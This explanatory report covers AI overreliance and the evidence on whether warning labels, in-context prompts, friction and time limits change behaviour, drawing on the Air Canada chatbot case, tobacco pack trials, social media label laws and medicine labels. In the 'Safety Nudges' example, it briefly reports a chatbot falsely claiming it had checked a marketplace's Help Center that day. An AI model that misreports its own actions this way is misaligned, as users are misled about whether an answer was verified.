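# Which Warnings, Prompts and Limits Change How People Use AI

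## What overreliance on AI is and what is done to reduce it

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Chatbots write just as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right, so users often can't tell from an answer that it is wrong. Companies have responded with warning labels, prompts, time limits and designs that require more effort from users, and legislators have begun to write such measures into law. All these measures are older than chatbots, and their effects on behaviour have been studied for much longer on cigarette packs, medicine labels, gambling sites and social media.

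A small-claims case from Canada is an everyday example of overreliance. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's discount for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly replied that travellers could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. Moffatt bought a ticket for $794.98 that day and a return ticket for $845.38 five days later, then applied for a refund, which the airline refused to pay.

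The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to Air Canada's policy page, which gave the correct rule that claims could not be made after travel. Moffatt did phone the airline the same day to check how large the discount would be. There is no evidence that anyone on the call mentioned the rule about late claims.

Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on its site. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) decided the claim for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The airline also cited terms in its tariff but never filed a copy, so the decision does not settle whether a written disclaimer would have protected the airline.

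### Overreliance, underreliance and dependence

Researchers use rates to measure how often overreliance happens, because a single case cannot show this. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, sorts people's responses to AI outputs into four categories.

| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
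| Output is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Overreliance is the share of wrong AI outputs that people accept, and underreliance is the share of right outputs that they reject. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right outputs and rejecting the wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses a definition that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

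Judging a warning requires both the overreliance rate and the underreliance rate. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and a user accepts them all. Overreliance is 100%, because the user accepted all ten wrong answers, and underreliance is zero. Now suppose a stern warning leads the same user to reject half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. Overreliance falls to 50%, but underreliance rises to 50%. The user has avoided five wrong answers but rejected 45 right ones. The more accurate the chatbot, the more right answers the user rejects with this warning for each wrong one avoided.

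The table also works only if an output is wholly right or wholly wrong and somebody knows which, and Passi and colleagues warn that generative AI often breaks both assumptions. The answer Moffatt received, for example, was right that Air Canada offered bereavement fares but wrong that they could be claimed after the flight. Zero overreliance is also not always a sensible target. Passi and colleagues borrow an example from Fok and Weld (2023), in which a person is right 60% of the time at a task and an AI system 99.999% of the time. A person who is unsure does well to defer to the system, but deferring counts as overreliance in the table on the rare occasions when the system is wrong.

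Overreliance in this sense refers to what people do, whatever their attitude toward AI. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from trust because people also rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload. A programmer who distrusts AI-written code but ships it, flaws included, to meet a deadline has still overrelied on AI.

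Dependence, a different problem, is heavy or compulsive use of a chatbot that the user finds hard to reduce. Ibrahim and colleagues draw a related distinction between overreliance, a failure of judgment in a single instance, and overdependence, a pattern of substituting the machine for one's own judgment and learning. They also describe an emotional form, in which users become inappropriately attached to a chatbot. Overreliance and overdependence can reinforce each other, but each can arise alone. Moffatt asked a chatbot about one fare, so a daily time limit would not have prevented the financial loss. Someone who spends every evening with a companion chatbot may never act on a false statement, and small print about factual errors will not reduce the time they spend with it.

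### From a message to a changed decision

A warning leads to a better decision only if the user notices it, doubts the particular answer, checks that answer, and decides differently because of what the check turned up. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research relevant to chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff, and name the steps after noticing. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be inaccurate or may need checking. Verification is checking it against one or more other sources. Reliance is whether the answer affects the decision. They also distinguish attempted from successful verification, since a person can check an answer and still miss the error.

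People can stop at any step. Some doubt an answer and use it anyway, and others reject an answer without learning whether it was wrong. Moffatt seems not to have doubted the reply. Nothing in it looked odd, and the phone call suggests that Moffatt was willing to check.

Of the 18 studies Blanchard and colleagues tabulate, all examine reliance, six examine verification and two examine skepticism. Even when researchers design a cue to raise doubt, they mostly infer the doubt from a change in the final decision. This is a serious gap when a warning fails, because if researchers record only that people kept accepting wrong answers, they can't tell whether people overlooked the warning, read it but didn't doubt the particular answer, or checked and missed the error. Larger type might help people who overlooked the warning, but it wouldn't help those who checked in the wrong place.

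Most people no longer seem to lack a general awareness that AI makes mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they check its output at least sometimes, though this figure may be too high because people like to report good habits. About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know, which won't catch errors that look plausible. Some don't check because, as one respondent put it, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

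### Four kinds of format

A *warning label* is a fixed message about a product's risks, shown to every user whatever they are doing. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 participants in which a banner stayed above the chat window throughout the conversation. The two stronger versions of the banner disclosed that the chatbot was sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with and flatter users even when they were wrong.

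An *in-context prompt* appears while a person is making a decision and is about that decision. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a participant who asked a chatbot about seller fees on an online marketplace. The reply gave specific commission rates and processing charges and cited the marketplace's Help Center as their source. An on-screen nudge flagged the fee schedule as unsupported. A later reply included the claim that the chatbot had checked the Help Center that day, which it had no way of doing, and a second nudge flagged that claim. The participant rated both nudges helpful and reported learning that the fees might be inaccurate. In Blanchard and colleagues' terms, this response is skepticism, which is two steps short of a changed decision.

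*Friction* is a deliberate delay or extra step before a person can get or use something. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of an extra click that slows users down at a critical decision point. They also count disclaimers as friction, but a disclaimer that a user can ignore adds no delay or step, so it belongs with the labels.

A *time limit* caps how long a person may use a product, and the user, the company or the law may set it. For example, a companion app might lock after an hour's use each day. A break reminder is weaker because it only suggests stopping. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced "gentle reminders during long sessions to encourage breaks" in ChatGPT. The company presented them as a way to keep users in control of their time, so they address dependence but not wrong answers.

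### What chatbots show users now

The most familiar AI warning is a line of small print near the chat box. *AI Disclaimers* (2024), a blog post, recorded several of these lines in June 2024. ChatGPT's was "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Claude's and Gemini's also asked users to double-check responses, while Perplexity had no explicit disclaimer. OpenAI gives fuller advice outside the chat, on a help page titled *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* As of October 2026, the page warned that ChatGPT can sound confident when it is wrong, and advised people to treat its output as a first draft and open the sources it cites. Microsoft's bluntest warning is in the terms of use for its Copilot assistant, where few users will look. Tom's Hardware reported that these terms describe the product as being for entertainment purposes only.

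Warnings can also appear in the answer itself, but medical disclaimers have become much less common. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions, based on common internet searches, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They looked for explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. These appeared in 26.3% of answers from 2022 models and 0.97% of answers from 2025 models. For questions about mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, the share fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models.

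Disclaimers clearly became less common, but the rate of decline is less certain. The estimate of 8.1 percentage points a year comes from a line fitted to four yearly averages, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only 2022 model in the study. Its disclaimers were also oddly distributed, appearing in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but 0.3% of those on medication safety and drug interactions.

It is unclear why the medical disclaimers disappeared. Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies human interaction with AI at MIT, told O'Donnell in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* that removing them makes people worry less about false advice and so use the chatbots more. But Sharma and colleagues also found that disclaimers on medical images were rarer in models with better diagnostic accuracy (a correlation of −0.64), so developers may simply have thought the warnings less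 necessary.

However, Sharma and colleagues' finding that disclaimers disappeared holds only for a narrow definition, which excludes advice to see a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) counted such advice in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* and found it in 97% of 908 answers that four models gave to real patients' questions in July 2025. The advice was worded more urgently for more urgent cases.

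Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, measured both kinds of message in the same 35,055 answers that 41 models gave to mental health questions. An AI judge found a statement that the model was not qualified in 11% of answers and advice to consult a professional in 85%. The 85% may be too high, because human coders found such advice in 74% of a validation sample where the judge found it in 85%. Twenty-one of the models disclaimed in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. Disclaimer rates have not all moved in the same direction over time. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers from Grok 3, but Grok 4.3, a later model from the same company, included one in more than half of its answers to patients and caregivers in the newer audit, though the comparison is rough because the questions differed.

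All three teams queried the models through programming interfaces, so their counts leave out any disclaimers that an app displays around the answer. Many models' answers now rarely include a statement of what the model is not, but nearly always include advice to a layperson on whom to consult. Kelley and colleagues' respondents would probably approve, since they marked the sample notice "Verify the results" as helpful four times as often as unhelpful, compared with 1.5 times for "AI can make mistakes". These ratings don't show whether people would follow the notices.

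### Five views of what to do

People who want to warn everyone would put a notice beside Air Canada's chatbot, because a label costs little and reaches every customer. Those who favour specific, tested instructions would have the notice send customers to the fare rules before they buy, and would first test the wording on real travellers. Others would interrupt the decision with a prompt on the payment page, where Moffatt was about to buy a full-price ticket. Advocates of limits on use are concerned with people who cannot stop using a chatbot, so their remedy would not have helped Moffatt. Some would change the system rather than the customer's behaviour, so that the chatbot quotes the airline's actual policy or declines to answer.

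## The case for warning labels: what cigarette packs show

Supporters of warning labels argue mainly that the labels reach smokers often and cost little. Noar, Hall and colleagues (2015) estimated in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* that a pack-a-day smoker could see the pack 7,300 times a year, far more often than they would see any advertising campaign. Manufacturers print the warnings on packs they sell anyway, so maintaining them costs the public little.

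Low cost and wide reach matter because the effect on any one person may be small. The US advertising campaign Tips from Former Smokers cost $54 million for three months and raised quit attempts by only 3.7 percentage points, but that meant an estimated 1.64 million more attempts nationwide. Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016) cite these figures in *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* to argue that even a modest effect from a label on every pack would be well worth having. Labels also leave the choice to the smoker.

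Most governments have accepted this argument for tobacco. The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, an international treaty, calls for large warnings on packs, and its guidelines describe pictures as "far more effective" than text alone. By 2015, 77 countries and jurisdictions required picture warnings, and the number has since passed 120. In June 2024, Vivek Murthy, then US Surgeon General, made a similar case for a warning label on social media.

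The United States was the first country to put warnings on cigarettes, in 1966, but it has not ratified the World Health Organization's tobacco control treaty. Congress ordered picture warnings in 2009, and tobacco companies sued. In 2012 a federal appeals court rejected the designs proposed by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), saying the agency had "not provided a shred of evidence" that pictures reduce smoking.

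### Trials with smokers

The court had a point about behaviour. Noar and colleagues pooled 37 experiments with 33,613 people and found that picture warnings did better than text warnings on 12 of 17 outcomes, including attention and the intention to quit. But most of the experiments showed people warnings on a screen and asked for their reactions. Only one measured smoking, and it found no change among its 56 smokers.

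Brewer and colleagues then tested picture warnings on real packs with 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina, who brought an eight-day supply of cigarettes to each weekly visit. Staff randomly assigned each smoker to have either a picture warning stuck on the top half of the front and back of each pack or one of the existing text warnings stuck on the side. Over four weeks, 40% of the picture group and 34% of the text group reported at least one attempt to quit that lasted a day or longer (odds ratio 1.29, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.54). By the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group said they had not smoked for a week. About 17 people had to carry picture packs for one more to try to quit, and about 53 for one more to go a week without smoking.

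About 26% of each group had tried to quit in the month before the trial, and attempts rose even in the text group, whose packs carried the familiar wording. Part of that rise may come from asking people every week instead of once. Brewer and colleagues also acknowledge that their surveys may have made participants think more about their smoking. Only the six-point gap between the groups is evidence for the new labels, and it does not show the effect of the pictures alone, because the new labels were also larger, more prominent and differently worded.

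Unlike the cigarette trial, *Little Cigar and Cigarillo Graphic Health Warnings and Quitting Behaviors* (Goldstein, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) included a group that saw no study warnings. The study followed, online for 21 days, 1,029 US adults who smoked little cigars or cigarillos. One group regularly viewed a mock pack with a picture warning, another viewed the same pack with the FDA's text warning, and the third only answered questions about smoking.

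Pictures clearly raised the intention to quit, which ended at 2.9 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.5 for text and 2.6 for no warning. The effect on quit attempts was less clear, because attempts rose significantly more with pictures than with text, but not significantly more than with no warning. At the start, 24% of the picture group reported a recent attempt, compared with 16% of the no-warning group. Pictures also led people to forgo cigars more often than text or no warning did.

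The text warnings did no better than no warning on any of the four measures of cutting down (stubbing out or forgoing little cigars, and the same for cigarillos). The text group scored slightly lower on all four, but the differences were small enough to be chance. All three groups had been seeing real text warnings on their own packs most of the time, so the trial tested extra exposure to a familiar message. Still, frequent chatbot users are in roughly the same position, since they see the same line of small print each time they open the chatbot.

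The main contrary evidence comes from a San Diego trial, *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers’ Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021). The researchers sold cigarettes through a study website for three months to 357 daily smokers who were not ready to quit. They randomly assigned each smoker to receive ordinary US packs, plain packs without branding, or packs with Australian warning pictures, such as a gangrenous foot. Smokers with picture packs came to think about quitting more often than those with ordinary packs (a difference of 0.55 standard deviations), and they enjoyed their cigarettes less.

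But every group cut down by about two cigarettes a day, and the picture group's reduction was only 0.2 cigarettes larger than the ordinary-pack group's (95% confidence interval from 1.8 fewer cigarettes to 1.3 more). Saliva tests for cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, showed no difference either. *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Pack–Hiding Behavior Among Smokers* (Pierce, Kealey and colleagues, 2022) did find a change in the same trial: the share of smokers who hid their packs at least some of the time rose from 41% to 57% with the pictures. A month after the picture packs stopped, that share was back to its old level.

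### Why the trials disagree

One likely reason is that the studies recruited different kinds of smokers. Brewer and colleagues took volunteers from the general population, a quarter of whom had tried to quit in the previous month and a fifth of whom did not smoke every day. Strong and colleagues excluded anyone who was ready to quit. Pictures may influence smokers who already want to quit but not those who don't. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because more than 40% of the San Diego smokers had made a serious attempt to quit within the past year.

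The trials also measured different outcomes. A smoker who stops on Tuesday and relapses on Thursday has made a quit attempt but has barely changed that month's consumption. The quit attempts were also self-reported. Participants in Brewer and colleagues' trial could see the labels on their packs, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear and exaggerated their attempts, which they could not do with a cotinine level.

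Finally, the San Diego trial was too small to settle whether pictures help people quit. After three months, 5.5% of the picture group and 4.7% of the ordinary-pack group had gone 30 days without smoking. The odds ratio was 1.1, with a confidence interval from 0.32 to 3.79, which includes Brewer and colleagues' estimate of 1.53 for a week without smoking. Exposure was also diluted, because only about 60% of those with study-made packs got more than half of their cigarettes from them. The trial does make it unlikely that the pictures cut consumption by more than about two cigarettes a day, but it could easily have missed an effect as modest as the one in the larger trial.

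At least one study has measured lower toxicant exposure when smokers saw a picture warning, though with waterpipes rather than cigarettes. Shaukat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Waterpipe-specific pictorial health warning labels are effective in reducing subjective measures*, had 100 young waterpipe smokers complete two 45-minute sessions, one with a picture warning on the device and one without. A single session with the warning doesn't show whether the effect would last through months of daily use, and because participants experienced both conditions, they could probably tell what the study was about.

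### Countries that changed their packs

National data cover far more smokers, for much longer, than any of these trials. Strong and colleagues cite an analysis of Canadian data over time that linked picture warnings with less smoking, and an analysis of similar data from 60 countries that found no link. Governments rarely change only the packs, which weakens such before-and-after studies. If a country adds pictures and raises its tobacco tax in the same year, researchers can't tell from a fall in smoking which change caused it, and smoking may have been falling already.

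Surveys that follow individual smokers can also leave cause and effect unclear. The European Union's picture warnings arrived in the Netherlands in May 2016. *How the New European Union's (Pictorial) Tobacco Health Warnings Influence Quit Attempts* (van Mourik, Candel and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,017 Dutch smokers late that year and again a year later. By the second survey, 27% had tried to quit and 10% had succeeded. Smokers who noticed the warnings more also worried more about their health, and those who worried more were more likely to intend to quit and then to try. But the first survey took place after the new packs had gone on sale, and the study had no comparison group. The warnings may have made people worry, or people who were already worried may have paid more attention to them.

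*The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, a systematic review, counted 26 studies without randomization and only nine with it. The randomized trials deserve more weight, even though there are fewer of them. Together they suggest that large pictures prompt some extra attempts to quit, at least among smokers who are open to the idea, but an effect on how much people smoke remains unproven.

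### How pictures work without changing beliefs

In *Understanding Why Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Quit Attempts*, Brewer, Parada and colleagues (2019) went back to the 2,149 smokers from the four-week trial and found almost no sign that health warnings work by telling people about a risk. The averages at the end of the trial show this pattern.

| Measure after four weeks | Text warning | Picture warning |
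| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking about the warning (1 to 5) | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Fear caused by the warning (1 to 5) | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Conversations about the warning in the past week | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Intention to quit (1 to 4) | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Perceived likelihood of harm from smoking (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The pictures raised attention, unpleasant feelings and conversation, but smokers in both groups judged smoking equally dangerous. Brewer and colleagues concluded in 2019 that perceived risk explained none of the effect on quit attempts. In their account, the pictures upset people and kept them thinking about a danger they already knew about. People with picture packs also tried harder not to look at the warnings, and those who did so made more attempts to quit, which fits this account.

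The trial assigned the pictures at random, so they caused the fear and the conversations. It is less certain that the fear and conversations led people to quit, because the smokers who felt afraid or talked to friends may have been closer to quitting in the first place. The Dutch survey is partly consistent with the trial. Smokers who noticed the warnings knew more about the health risks, but their knowledge did not predict quitting. The survey differs from the trial in that attitudes and worries did predict quitting. The trial is better evidence of what the pictures changed, because the survey cannot separate cause from effect.

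This mechanism complicates the claim that labels merely inform a free choice. US courts had objected to the FDA's pictures as "unabashed attempts to evoke emotion" that would "browbeat consumers into quitting". Brewer replied, in UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Picture warnings on cigarette packs change behavior because they are upsetting* (2018), that the courts had misunderstood how people absorb information, and that "feelings add meaning to facts". Both sides are describing the same emotional effect. Smokers are still free to smoke, but the picture labels seem to change their behaviour by making smoking harder to put out of mind. A government that wanted only to inform people would have little reason to choose them.

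### Warning labels on social media

In 2025, Minnesota became the first US state to pass a law requiring mental health warnings on social media, and California and New York followed. According to SAVE (2026), a suicide-prevention group that campaigned for the Minnesota law, the label must tell users that prolonged use can be hazardous to their mental health and direct them to resources such as the 988 crisis line. The tobacco research suggests that including a helpline is sensible. Brewer and colleagues left the quitline number off their pictures because it was disputed in the tobacco lawsuits. They suspected that the labels would have worked better with it, because fear fades quickly unless people can act on it.

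The law was due to take effect on July 1, 2026. That morning MPR News (2026) checked several social media sites and found no labels. NetChoice, a trade association that represents social media companies, had sued, and the state attorney general's office said it was not yet enforcing the law. NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) objects that the law forces sites to show a state-authored warning "to every user every single time they access the site", which supporters consider the labels' great advantage.

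In its reply, *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026), Minnesota accuses social media companies of copying the tobacco industry by assuring the public that their products are safe while knowing otherwise, and then invoking the First Amendment against warning labels. This argument is about how companies behave, and it gives no reason to think that a label would change how long anyone spends on an app. The two sides were still arguing in mid-August, when MediaPost's *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate* (2026) reported the attorney general's view that there was "little risk that the Act will chill speech".

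Other states face similar suits. A federal court blocked a Colorado law that would have made platforms send minors regular pop-up notifications (Beecher Local, *NetChoice scores legal win in social media warning lawsuit*, November 2025). California's label law, Assembly Bill 56, had been challenged by October 2026, before it had taken effect (Bilyk, *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*, 2026). NetChoice argues in that case that the state cannot make platforms "act as a mouthpiece" for the government (Law360, *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*).

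These disputes make it harder to find out whether such labels work. Minnesota's law would have shown users across the state the same message from a known date, while most other states had no such message. Researchers could have compared use before and after that date, in Minnesota and elsewhere. They cannot make that comparison until the labels appear on screen.

### What carries over to AI

The arguments about cost and reach apply even more strongly to chatbots. A company can add a line beneath a chat box for almost nothing, and everyone who opens the chat can see it. The evidence on effectiveness applies much less well, because the most successful cigarette labels were large pictures of disease. Today's chatbot disclaimers look more like the text warnings used as the weak comparison in those trials. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which advocates for picture warnings, argues that US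 smokers have grown so used to the old text that they no longer notice it.

Making the AI label bigger and more frightening would not solve the problem, because the label has to tell people to check a chatbot's answers, not to stop using it. A cigarette label can tell every smoker to stop because every cigarette is harmful. But most answers from a good chatbot are right, so a label that put people off all of them would mainly cause underreliance.

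Asking chatbot users to check answers is harder than asking smokers to put down a cigarette. Smokers need no further information to do that, however hard they find it, but chatbot users first have to suspect a particular answer. A fixed label can't help with that because it is the same for right and wrong answers.

The way cigarette warnings work is also a poor fit for AI. Pictures on packs seem to work by attaching an unpleasant feeling to the product, which is useful for cigarettes because the feeling is always warranted. The same feeling about a chatbot would put people off its good answers as much as its bad ones. Telling people that AI makes mistakes would do little more, since most of them already know.

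Dependence is a closer match to smoking. Someone who wants to spend less time with a companion chatbot but can't doesn't need to work out which of its replies are true. "Use this less" may be good advice whatever the chatbot has just written, so a fixed label can carry it. Even so, the San Diego smokers thought more about quitting for three months but kept smoking about as much as everyone else.

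## The case for specific, tested instructions: what medicine labels show

Medicines are a closer comparison for AI than cigarettes, because an approved medicine usually does more good than harm when people take it as directed. Much of the harm comes from misuse, such as taking too much or combining drugs that are unsafe together. A medicine label therefore has to deter some people from taking the drug without discouraging the rest. Similarly, an AI warning has to help people reject wrong answers without making them distrust right ones.

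People who take medicine labels as their model believe that information works when readers can learn from it what the specific risk is, how large it is and what to do about it, and when someone has tested it on ordinary users before release. By this standard, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." is a poor label. Users can't tell from it which mistakes to expect or how often, and they have to work out for themselves what is important and where to check it.

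### The drug facts box

The best-known evidence for giving people numbers comes from two randomized trials that Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch of Dartmouth Medical School published in 2009. They objected that US drug advertisements gave no data on how well the drugs worked. They proposed a drug facts box instead, a short table showing what happened in clinical trials to people who took the drug and people who didn't, including the most common side effects.

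Wiencke, in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*, describes both trials. In the first, 231 adults saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, with invented names but real data. One drug was clearly better. The 109 people in the facts box group also saw a box for each drug, while the other 122 saw the standard summary of risks and side effects. Of the facts box group, 70% correctly judged the better drug "a lot more effective", compared with 8% of the others. The gap was narrower when people had to choose a drug: 68% of the facts box group picked the better one, compared with about 30% of the others, according to Woloshin in WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?*

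The second trial used two heart drugs. Among people who saw the boxes, 72% correctly identified how much one of the drugs reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of those who didn't. In the group without boxes, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

These effects are very large, but the choices were hypothetical. Participants, aged 35 to 70, mailed in their answers, as The Doctor Will See You Now reported, and nobody had to buy or take anything. The trials also don't show that a table works better than prose. *Risk communication in tables versus text* points out that most studies of fact boxes gave the comparison group different information, so the advantage may come from the content rather than the layout. For example, people who receive only a list of side effects can hardly work out how effective a drug is.

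A more recent trial, *Public Understanding of Risk and Benefit of Mifepristone* (2025), added numbers without changing the layout. It randomly assigned 330 women to read the FDA's proposed one-page handout on the drug, the same handout with numbers for risks and benefits added, or the manufacturer's longer leaflet. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Updated Drug Information Handout Outdoes FDA’s Version*, the version with numbers was more informative than the FDA's and left readers feeling better equipped to decide. So numbers seem to help on their own, at least with understanding. The trial did not track what the women did afterwards.

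### How people read medicine labels

Many people struggle with information much simpler than a table of trial results. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that as many as 77 million US adults would have difficulty with common health tasks such as following a prescription label. An instruction like "Take two twice daily" is short, but the reader has to work out when to take the tablets and how many to take in a day.

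Plainer wording on medicine labels doesn't always help measurably. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions*, a systematic review, includes a 2018 pilot trial by McManus and colleagues with 76 hospital patients. Some patients got standard labels, and others got labels that gave each dose its own line and time of day, such as "Take 2 tablets in the morning and 2 tablets in the evening". The patients answered questions about five drugs and sorted them into a 24-hour pill box.

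The plainer labels made no significant difference overall, or among the 45% of patients with limited health literacy, who might have been expected to gain most. Patients who said they found instructions hard to understand scored higher with the plainer labels (10.0 against 8.4), but a difference in one subgroup may be chance. The trial had only 76 patients, so it could also have missed a modest benefit.

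A clearer label can also fail because people stop taking medicines for many reasons other than confusion, including cost and side effects. When the US retailer Target redesigned its pharmacy packaging, its customers were no more likely than other pharmacies' customers to keep to their treatment.

Labels matter even more for medicines sold without prescription, because no doctor has to be involved. *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* (Catlin and Brass, 2018) reviews nearly 20 years of research on their standard label. In one study, only 48% of people said they always read the directions on a pain reliever before using it. In another, only about 24% of people who used products containing acetaminophen (paracetamol) knew both that the drug was in them and that they shouldn't take two such products together. In diaries kept afterwards, people who lacked this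 knowledge were more likely to report use that departed from the directions.

Specific wording seems to improve what people intend to do. Catlin and Brass describe a test of a revised acetaminophen warning that was clearer about liver damage, the seriousness of an overdose and what to do about one. People who read it gave more accurate answers about how they would act than people who read the existing label. But such tests took place in simulated settings, and Catlin and Brass complain that experts often recommend new warnings without testing them. Each addition makes the label longer, and drawing attention to one warning may distract from the others.

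### The antidepressant warning

The US warning on antidepressants for young people is the most disputed case of a drug warning that may have done harm. In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. It later extended the warning to young adults.

The warning was based on a pooled analysis of 24 short randomized trials with more than 4,400 young patients, which Dawson and Pies (2026) summarise in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* Suicidal thoughts or behaviour occurred in 4% of patients on antidepressants and 2% of those on a placebo. None of the patients died by suicide. Dawson and Pies object that such figures combine passing thoughts with attempts, and thoughts predict later suicide poorly.

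The FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients on antidepressants more closely and, according to a 2020 commentary on the dispute, did not intend to discourage appropriate prescribing. Soumerai and colleagues (2024), in *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, found 34 studies and relied on the 11 whose designs best guarded against bias. Visits to doctors for depression fell by 20% to 40% and antidepressant use by 20% to 50%, according to The Hospitalist's summary of the results. Only one study measured whether doctors monitored patients more closely, and it found no evidence that they did. Doctors and families seem to have treated the warning as a reason to avoid the drugs rather than use them carefully.

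Researchers disagree much more about whether this led to more deaths. Soumerai and colleagues report marked increases in suicide deaths and in poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which they use as a proxy for suicide attempts. *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014), an earlier study that Soumerai also worked on, found an increase in poisonings but no change in suicide deaths in any age group.

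The changes Lu and colleagues found look larger in relative terms than in absolute terms. Among adolescents, antidepressant use fell by 31% and poisonings rose by 21.7%, according to PsychiatryOnline's *Are FDA Antidepressant Warnings Linked to Rise in Youth Suicides?* (2014). The Mental Elf, a mental health research blog, reported that in absolute terms, use fell by 0.70 percentage points and poisonings rose by 0.002 points. That is about 700 fewer users and two more poisonings for every 100,000 adolescents. Facts boxes are meant to prevent this kind of confusion.

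Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, defend the warning and dispute the evidence that it caused harm. An influential 2007 study blamed the warning for a rise in US youth suicides from 2003 to 2004. They object that the boxed warning arrived only in October 2004 and that the rate barely changed in 2005. The FDA had issued public advisories since 2003, however, which weakens this objection. Their criticism of using poisonings to measure suicide attempts is stronger. They cite researchers who consider it a poor measure, and find it illogical that fewer prescriptions for psychiatric drugs would lead to more poisonings with them. Barber, Azrael and Miller, in a letter quoted by BMJ, likewise concluded that the evidence showed no increase in attempts or deaths. Lu and colleagues defended their interpretation but agreed that studies like theirs can be interpreted in more than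 one way.

Spielmans and colleagues also cite more recent data in which youth suicides rose alongside antidepressant prescriptions. But that comparison has the same weakness as the ones they criticise, because many other things changed over the same years.

A warning's effect is also hard to separate from the effect of news about it. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* found that use of the most common type of antidepressant in the Netherlands and the UK changed during periods of intense coverage. The changes were temporary, and overall use doubled between 2000 and 2010.

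There is fairly strong evidence that young Americans received less treatment after the warnings, but only weak evidence that more of them died as a result. Less treatment would still be a serious side effect even without more deaths, because some of the young people who went untreated would probably have benefited from it. Rejecting useful treatment because of a true but general warning is the medical equivalent of underreliance on AI. The antidepressant warning named a specific risk and had a sensible purpose, so being specific is not enough to prevent this.

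Britain is now trying a more detailed approach. In October 2026 its medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), announced a boxed warning for the leaflets in antidepressant packs, along with a patient card and a further leaflet due in 2027. MHRA's *Antidepressants* (2026) advises doctors to tell patients to seek urgent help for new or worsening suicidal thoughts, and not to stop their medicine without first speaking to a professional. It also gives phone numbers to call for urgent help. The advice about stopping addresses the problem that followed the American warning, but it is too early to know whether patients will follow it.

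### Three studies before a drug goes on sale

When a company wants to sell a drug without a prescription, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may ask for three kinds of consumer study to check whether people can use the label before the drug goes on sale. The FDA's *Drug Application Process for Nonprescription Drugs* describes these studies.

The first is a label comprehension study. Participants read the proposed label and keep it in front of them while they answer questions about imaginary people, such as whether a pregnant woman may take the drug. FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) recommends including people with low literacy and setting a target in advance for each crucial message. The label passes if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for correct answers is above the target. Suppose the target is 80% and 85% of participants answer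 correctly. With 100 participants, the interval runs from about 78% to 92%, so the label fails. With 400, it runs from about 81.5% to 88.5%, so the label passes. Companies can revise a label and test it again.

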